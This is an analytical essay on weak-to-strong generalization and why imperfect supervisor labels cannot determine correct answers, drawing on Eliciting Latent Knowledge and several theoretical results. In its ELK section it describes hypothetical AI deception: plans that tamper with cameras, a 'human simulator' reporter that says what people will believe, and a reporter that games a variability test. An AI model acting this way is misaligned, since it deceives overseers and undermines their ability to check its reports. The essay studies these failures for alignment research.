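Until someone tests the analogy between weak models and human supervisors, it gives little reason to discount the shortfall. Researchers can add to the experiment most of what makes laboratory recovery too low, and filtering and debate already do so in part. Laboratory recovery may also be too high, because a future student may predict people well, know things nobody has written down, and have reasons not to show them. Better supervision doesn't obviously fix any of those problems. Current students are bad at copying their supervisors and have probably read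 about the task, which should make recovery easier, yet naive fine-tuning still leaves much of the gap unrecovered. This makes the shortfall more worrying for anyone who hopes to use the same method with people.

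## What imperfect labels cannot determine

A shortfall could remain even with the best possible training method and human supervisors, because the weak labels might not contain enough information to recover the missing answers. If two different sets of correct answers would produce exactly the same questions and weak labels, no method can determine which set is correct without an assumption or some clean labels.

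If a supervisor could make any pattern of mistakes, any set of correct answers would fit any set of labels. Li and Cai prove this for numerical labels, which stay the same if some amount is added to the true values and subtracted from the supervisor's errors. Every success in weak-to-strong training therefore depends on an assumption, for example that the supervisor's mistakes are random or that the student already tends toward the correct answers. The ceiling explanation becomes interesting when the assumptions people are willing to make still do not determine the correct answers.

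### Telling the truth and predicting the label

Alignment researchers worried about this before the first weak-to-strong experiment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look fine whatever had happened. The prediction model may well represent the tampering, but people watching the footage wouldn't see it.

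The obvious remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about what the prediction model knows. Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a person labels each case by watching the video and deciding whether the diamond is safe. Two reporters could learn from those labels:

| What happened | What the video shows | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts the person | Person's label |
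|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is still there | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

*Eliciting latent knowledge* led to a contest for solutions. The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, calls the truthful behaviour "direct translation" because it maps the model's picture of the world onto the person's. The alternative, the "human simulator", translates only the observations correctly, then fills in everything else as the person would.

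If the training data contain only the first two kinds of case, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. If the data include the picture trick, the human simulator fits better, because the person's label is wrong. In a weak-to-strong experiment, where many labels are wrong, a standard loss favours the simulator.

Questioning the model doesn't help much. In an imagined conversation in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a person asks a model whether it is now completely honest. The model gives the answer the person is most likely to believe, which is yes. An honest model would also answer yes, so the answer doesn't show whether the model is honest.

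One could try to favour the truthful reporter by assuming that its answers should vary more with the prediction model's internal state than the human simulator's, which depend only on what a person could observe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to reward reporters whose answers are more variable, and a way to defeat them. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would vary a great deal without reporting what happened. Where simulating the person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple reporters would not rule it out.

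This limit comes from the source of the labels, so it affects any method that chooses between reporters by how well they fit a person's answers. But the argument shows only that the human simulator is possible, and whether training would produce it depends on the student.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They define an honest agent as one that reports its beliefs, and formalise this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which variables affect which others and what an agent can observe.

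This limit applies to clean labels as well as weak ones, but it rules out only certainty and is little help in estimating how often training will fail. A method that worked 99% of the time would be consistent with the theorem, and so would one that examined the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly.

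### Two worlds with identical data

Li and Cai's example shows exactly what is missing. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can learn any weighted sum of u and z but cannot use v. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v for every input.

The correct answer is ½u + v in World A and −½u − v in World B. The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student are the same in both worlds. The student fits the labels as closely as it can by learning 2u + z and dropping v.

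Because the coin flips are independent, the mean squared error equals the sum of the squares of the coefficients that remain after subtracting the correct answer from the prediction.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor minus correct answer | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus correct answer | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
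| Student's squared error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Effect of training | 1 worse | 3 better |

The whole difference comes from v. The supervisor gets v exactly right in World A, but the student ignores it. A student that ignores v does better in World B because the supervisor gets it backwards there.

The imperfect labels don't determine PGR either. A student trained on clean labels would learn ½u or −½u and have an error of 1 in both worlds. Calculated from these errors, PGR is −0.44 in World A and 0.29 in World B.

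The student also disagrees with its supervisor by the same amount in both worlds, a misfit of 1. According to the misfit theorem, this student should improve by exactly 1, but the theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and here it can't. A researcher who knew that this assumption held could determine the gain without any clean labels.

A weaker assumption gives only a range for the improvement. If the part of the truth that the student cannot represent has a root mean square of ρ, the improvement lies between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. A researcher who could justify a ρ below 0.5 would therefore know that training helps. In the example, ρ is 1, so the range is −1 to 3.

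Not knowing which world is the true one can also add little error. A second supervisor in the example predicts −2u + z − v. A student trained on the average of the two supervisors' labels learns just z, and its error is 2.25 in both worlds. That is lower than either supervisor's error, and the best possible mixture would have reduced it only to 2. Averaging does well here because the supervisors' large errors in u cancel, which a researcher with real supervisors could not count on.

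### The price in clean labels

The researcher lacks a single number, the average of the correct answer multiplied by v. This average is 1 in World A and −1 in World B, and the improvement is 1 minus twice the average. One clean label is enough to identify the world, because the correct answer times v is always positive in World A (0.5 or 1.5) and always negative in World B (−0.5 or −1.5).

Clean labels are usually noisy, and the possibilities are rarely so far apart. Deciding whether training on a supervisor's labels helps takes a number of clean labels that grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the margin (how clearly the answer falls on one side), so halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

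Getting several such decisions right does not always take many more labels than getting one right. In simulations, Li and Cai increased the number of decisions from 2 to 256 and counted the labels needed to get all of them right 90% of the time. The count stayed at about 100 to 110 when all the decisions depended on the same missing number, but rose from 175 to 749 when the decisions were unrelated.

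Choosing how much weight to give each supervisor has a different price. With n clean labels, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

v₀² × d / n,

where v₀² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a clean label, and d measures how many independent directions are still in doubt. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1. Eight supervisors, a v₀² of 1 and 700 clean labels would give an expected loss of at most 7/700, or 0.01. The size of the student does not appear in the formula, because the labels only have to settle how to combine the supervisors and not teach the whole task.

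Knowing how the supervisors learned can lower d. A laboratory might know this for a small model, but nobody has a formula for how a person learned. Even exact knowledge isn't always enough. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors make the best possible use of their own features and have the same error in both worlds. Yet a student trained on one supervisor's labels has an error lower than that supervisor's by 1/6 in one world and higher by 5/2 in the other.

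These figures assume that the clean labels come from the same population of questions the student will face. Even then, if one question in 1,000 involves some unusual kind of fault, a random sample of 1,000 clean labels has a 37% chance of missing it. The problem is worse for superhuman work, because people may be unable to label the important questions correctly, however much time or money they spend.

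Li and Cai's formulas assume a linear student and squared error, so they apply to full fine-tuning only as an approximation. All the experiments use synthetic data. The impossibility result applies more broadly, because no choice of student or loss can distinguish two worlds whose data are identical.

### Limits that come from how the student learns

Other lower bounds on the student's error look like ceilings but have nothing to do with missing information. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error differs from its supervisor's by at most

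C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor).

Errors and disagreement are both average Kullback–Leibler divergences. The theorem assumes that every model gives every answer a probability of at least γ, and the constant C is (√2/γ) × log(1/γ). The formula limits the difference in both directions, so a student that stays close to its supervisor also can't be much worse than it.

A student therefore has to disagree often with its supervisor to improve a lot. Standard training minimises this disagreement, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself probably limits the improvement. They tested this on judgments of which response is more harmless. When students trained for more passes over the weak labels, they agreed more with their supervisors and became less accurate. GPT-2-XL, the largest model in its family, eventually became less accurate than the smallest, which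 had supervised it.

The formula gives a very loose numerical limit. If γ is 0.1, C is about 33. For a supervisor with an error of 0.5, the bound no longer rules out a perfect student once the disagreement passes about 0.00024. Standard inequalities give a smaller constant, about 7, but even then the bound stops constraining the student at a disagreement of 0.005. The bound holds for every student, but it restricts only those that imitate the supervisor closely. It is a limit on the loss, and a method that lets the student disagree can avoid it.

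*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter limit for a narrower case, close to the networks that Oliveira and Paquette study. The student again trains only its output layer, starting from zero, and the supervisor fits the truth as well as its own features allow. If the supervisor's squared error is L, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1, the student's error is at least ¾ × L², however long it trains.

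The reason is that such a student can only shrink the supervisor's predictions. These predictions consist of patterns that the student learns separately, and at any moment in training it has learned between none and all of each pattern. But a best-fitting supervisor's predictions are already too small, with a mean square of 1 − L compared with 1 for the correct answers, and shrinking them further can't restore what is missing.

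If the supervisor's error is 0.5, the student's error is at least 0.19, so PGR calculated from errors is at most about 0.63, assuming the ceiling model has zero error. This lower limit on the student's error, ¾ of the square of the supervisor's error, holds for any features the student might have, including pretrained ones. The slightly stricter limit from Oliveira and Paquette, the full square, applies when student and supervisor draw their features from the same source.

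Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker limit for chains of students, in which each student learns from the one before. Each student can still only shrink the labels it receives, so the last student's error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², or about L²/4 when L is small. Because this limit is weaker, such bootstrapping could help even here.

The limit depends on the student starting from zero, so it does not apply to a pretrained model that can already do some of the task when prompted.

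It also depends on squared error. If the correct answer is +1 and the student predicts +0.1, its squared error is 0.81, but it still classifies the example correctly because the sign is right. Wu and Sahai study classification in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), with inputs from a particular Gaussian model and weak labels whose accuracy approaches random guessing. Depending on the setting, the student either guesses at random too or generalizes successfully, even though each label is almost uninformative on its own.

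### What a pretrained student adds

A language model can learn from its pretraining data as well as from weak labels. In Li and Cai's example, the student's features are the same in both worlds. But people in World A and World B would write different things, so a model pretrained on their text would differ too. If the pretraining data contains evidence of the truth, the two worlds can be told apart, and the weak labels may only have to indicate a concept the student already has.

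Weak labels need to carry very little information when they only have to show which of two groups is which. They had this role in one of the methods from Anthropic's automated search, where a probe sorted comparisons into two groups without labels. If the probe is perfect and the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 100 randomly chosen weak labels would pick the wrong group about 2% of the time. It doesn't matter how systematic the supervisor's mistakes are, as long as it is right more often than wrong.

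Lang and colleagues' film-review experiment shows how much a student's representation can add to incomplete labels. Their rule labelled only reviews that contained "incredible" or "horrible". Across five runs, the student misclassified at most 16% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of the unlabelled positive ones. It had no labels for these reviews, so it must have used their similarity to labelled ones.

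Nobody can confirm from the weak labels alone that such an assumption holds. To check that their theory applied, Lang and colleagues had to know which labels were wrong, which is easy to determine for film reviews. A person supervising a superhuman model would have to trust the assumption, or test it on easier questions and hope the result also held for harder ones.

The reply also assumes that the student will prefer the right concept to other explanations of the labels. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student considers two explanations of its labels, "the correct answer, with random mistakes 30% of the time" and "whatever this supervisor would say". If the student can predict the supervisor perfectly, each label adds on average 0.88 bits of evidence for the second explanation. After 20 labels, the odds have shifted towards it by a factor of roughly 200,000. The student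 would still prefer the first explanation only if its pretraining favoured that explanation by more than this factor, and every further label raises the requirement.

Today's students can't do this. If one ever gets good at it, the calculation suggests that a few weak labels may be safer than many, because a few are enough to identify a concept and a great many can also teach the student the supervisor's labeling habits.

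*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around the problem by using evaluators of different quality. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is in each case, so it can learn how judgments change as evaluators improve. In deployment, they ask for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. Varying the evaluators adds information, because the differences between good and bad ones show which answers come from poor oversight. But the ideal evaluator is better than any in the training data. A model that treats it as a slightly more careful version of the best human evaluator would fit all the labels and still repeat any mistake that every evaluator makes.

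### Facts and wishes

The reply is weakest when the student has to learn what its supervisor wants. A student can learn a lot from other sources about whether a program will crash, and can use that knowledge to correct a careless reviewer's mistakes. But if it has to learn how blunt its supervisor wants feedback on their writing to be, pretraining can only show it what people usually like. If the supervisor's preference is unusual, their own answers may be the only evidence of it.

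The two-world problem then arises again in a form that knowledge of the world doesn't solve. Suppose someone regularly prefers the warmer of two answers, even when it is a little less accurate. They might value warmth and be choosing exactly what they want, or they might care only about accuracy and be misled by the friendly tone. Their choices are the same in both worlds, so a student could know every relevant fact about both answers and still not know which one to give.

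A human simulator, which predicts what a person would say, is a bad way to find out whether the diamond is in the vault, but it may be the best way to find out which colour they want the vault painted. Most real requests involve both fact and preference. Someone who asks for a program decides what it should do, but can easily be wrong about whether it works that way. A good student would defer to the person only on what the program should do, but a label such as "this program is better" doesn't separate that preference from the person's belief about whether the program works.

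Methods that recover more of the gap by trusting the student risk overruling the supervisor's genuine preferences when they are unusual. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 comparisons, and 200 of the labels differ from what the student expects. Of these, 100 are mistakes and 100 reflect an unusual but genuine preference. A student that copies every label gets 100 comparisons wrong. A student that overrules the supervisor on all 200 also gets 100 wrong, but its errors all fall where the supervisor's preference is unusual.

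Asking the person the same questions again wouldn't separate a steady preference from a steady bias.

In the original reward-modelling experiments, the "clean" labels were choices by human labellers, so the ceiling model learned their tastes and habits along with whatever makes a response good. A weak supervisor's labels reflect those tastes only imprecisely, and the student's pretraining may not supply the rest. This could explain some of the roughly 90% of the gap that was not recovered. It probably doesn't explain most of it, at least on ordinary chat data, because the automated search reached a PGR of 0.97 on a similar task. Much of what people want from a chatbot seems to be common enough for a model to have learned it already.

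Clean labels are also harder to define for wishes than for facts. A proof checker or an experiment can settle a factual question without the supervisor. A better label for a wish has to come from the same person under better conditions, perhaps with more time, a clear explanation of each option's consequences, or a chance to see the results. People may change their minds under those conditions, and they may disagree about which conditions are better. Li and Cai's result assumes that someone can say what the correct answer is, but for wishes that is part of what has to be decided.
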